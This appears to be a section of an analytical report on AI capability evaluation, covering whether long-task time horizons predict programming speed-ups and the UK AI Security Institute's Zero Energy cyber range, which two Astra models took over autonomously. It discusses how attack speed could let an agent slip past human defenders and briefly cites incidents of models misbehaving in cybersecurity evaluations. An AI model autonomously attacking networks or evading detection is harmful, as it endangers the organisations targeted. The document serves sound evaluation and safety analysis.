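In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar gap that Epoch AI found when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. A pass mark like this can hide a lot of progress, because a model that narrowly misses it fails just the same as one that falls far short. But the result does show that a top score on a general index isn't enough for this sort of job.

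### Did longer horizons bring larger effects?

The measured effects can be set beside the horizons of models from the same period.

| Comparison | 50% time horizon | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 tools against no AI | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Late 2025 tools against no AI, returning developers | 2.7 hours (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) to 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | Tasks took 18% less time |
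| Late 2025 tools against no AI, new developers | The same | Tasks took 4% less time |
| Fable 5 against Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6 | Work went 1.8 times as fast |

The effects are in the expected direction, but the horizons in the table are rough. METR gives an interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the developers in the trials used various tools.

With so few comparisons, almost any measure that rises over time, such as a model's release date or training cost, would match the effects equally well. The fixed-task pilot is stronger evidence that one model helps more than another, because people were randomly assigned to the models. It doesn't show that the horizon is the reason, since the two models differ in many other ways and a random guess about which would help more has a 50% chance of being right.

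A forecast requires an estimate of how much the effect will grow. Between the two trials, horizons rose by a factor of about 2.7 to 5.4, while the returning developers gained a factor of 1.45 in speed. Taken at face value, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a 17% to 29% increase in speed. If the same rule held for the fixed task, a 1.8-fold gain would require Fable 5 to have a horizon 5 to 14 times that of Opus 4.6, or roughly 60 to 175 hours.

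That is too long for METR to check with its January suite, whose measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. The rule also comes from comparisons with different people, tasks and baselines, so a failed forecast could have several causes. A real test would still use this kind of forecast. Before a trial, evaluators would publish the gain they expect from each model's long-task score, then randomly assign people to the models. Testing six models would be far more informative than testing two, because a random guess has only a 1 in 720 chance of putting six in the right order.

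METR's pre-release evaluations already include something close to a forecast. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and separately whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The answer to the first question could later be compared with what happened. Doing this for every release would show how often such judgements are right, but not how well long-task results alone predict the outcome.

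Randomised trials have tested whether AI tools speed up particular kinds of programming. The evidence linking long-task scores to the size of that speed-up is a handful of matching trends. The evidence that faster programming leads to faster AI research comes from economic models and one heavily redacted assessment.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

In hacking, the outcome is easier to define, because an agent either takes over a network or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are complete simulated networks. The agent has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails, all without human help.

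A range called The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted a vulnerable path for the agent to find. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range follows many standard defensive practices and has no attack path planted by its designers, so an agent has to find weaknesses they didn't know about. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

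| Model | Runs that took over Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI did not count a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

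A moderate improvement can compound over the many steps of an attack, so the jump from no successes to success in every run doesn't necessarily mean a sudden leap in ability. On a range with a planted path, evaluators can see such a jump coming by counting how many steps each model completes. Without a planted path, they have no fixed list of steps to count. GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close, and AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

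Both Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. This evidence about response processes makes it unlikely that the models passed by repeating a published solution.

### What success on Zero Energy leaves open

The range had automatic security controls but no people watching for attacks and responding to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

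An attack's running time would matter far more against defenders than it does on a benchmark. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack in each hour. An agent that needs 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would get through about 1% of the time. The chance would rise to 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 57% at the speed of its fastest run. The two models score almost the same on the undefended range, but GPT-6.2 Astra could be many times more dangerous on a defended one. A time horizon wouldn't show this difference either, because it doesn't include the agent's running time.

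A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one. If a model had a 30% chance of gaining that foothold, its chance of completing the whole attack would be at most 30%, even if it did the rest perfectly. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

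The error partly weakens AISI's conclusion that its results are good support for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both Astra models. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The results support the "new" and "hardened" parts, since the designers planted no attack path and had secured the network carefully. The support for "end-to-end" is weaker because the models skipped some of the beginning of the attack.

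Some other conditions made the test harder than a real attack, and some could have made it either harder or easier. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for similar networks attacked from the same starting point.

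GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which shows that it is very reliable there. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on that network is probably at least 78%. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 were on the same one. If Zero Energy were chosen at random from a large set of hardened networks, success on it would be consistent with the model being able to take over as few as 5% of them. Even 5% might be enough for an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies.

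AISI also ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. This is the right way to measure ability, but the results don't measure what a member of the public could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users.

### Time horizons for hacking

Placing Zero Energy on METR's time-horizon scale would require knowing how long skilled human attackers would take. Neither the five hours the model took nor the five months AISI needed can replace that figure. Some news coverage compared the two, but as Thesis9 points out, AISI spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

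METR's general horizon can't substitute for a hacking-specific one either. Its suite mixes cybersecurity with machine learning and other software work, and Anthropic's results suggest that progress in hacking can be uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations, but has a less clear advantage over Claude Mythos 5, which it matches or exceeds. A separate horizon for hacking would need enough timed security tasks to fit its own curve.

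Ranges like Zero Energy are hard to place on a time-horizon scale. Designers can plant an attack path and time people following it, but the task then tests whether an agent can find a weakness that somebody put there. Without a planted path, they may not know whether a person could get in at all, so they have to guess the human time. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. Models progressed from the easier range to the harder one between April and December, but we can't say how many doublings of a time horizon that represents.

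### From ranges to real attacks

Reports of real attacks leave out most of what an evaluator needs to check these scores. They mostly cover attacks that succeeded and were detected. For example, investigators might link 40 successful intrusions to one model and 10 to another. If criminals made 4,000 attempts with the first and 100 with the second, the second model's success rate was ten times as high. Investigators would also need to know how much of each attack a person carried out, since a model that can't complete an attack alone can still do most of the work.

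Incidents can show what models do when nobody has asked them to attack, which ranges don't show. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the greater uncertainty created by recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The change came from how models behaved, not from a higher score. Range results and incidents of this kind are therefore evidence about different things, and neither can confirm the other.

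AISI has directly observed two models taking over a hardened simulated network from a partial foothold, but its test doesn't show how well success on such a range predicts success against a real company with people defending it. The order of results in 2026 fits the idea that models which solve harder ranges are more dangerous, but AISI reported GPT-6.2 Astra's success after the fact and had expected the range to remain unsolved for longer. Even progress on AISI's own ranges has been hard to predict, and it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year.
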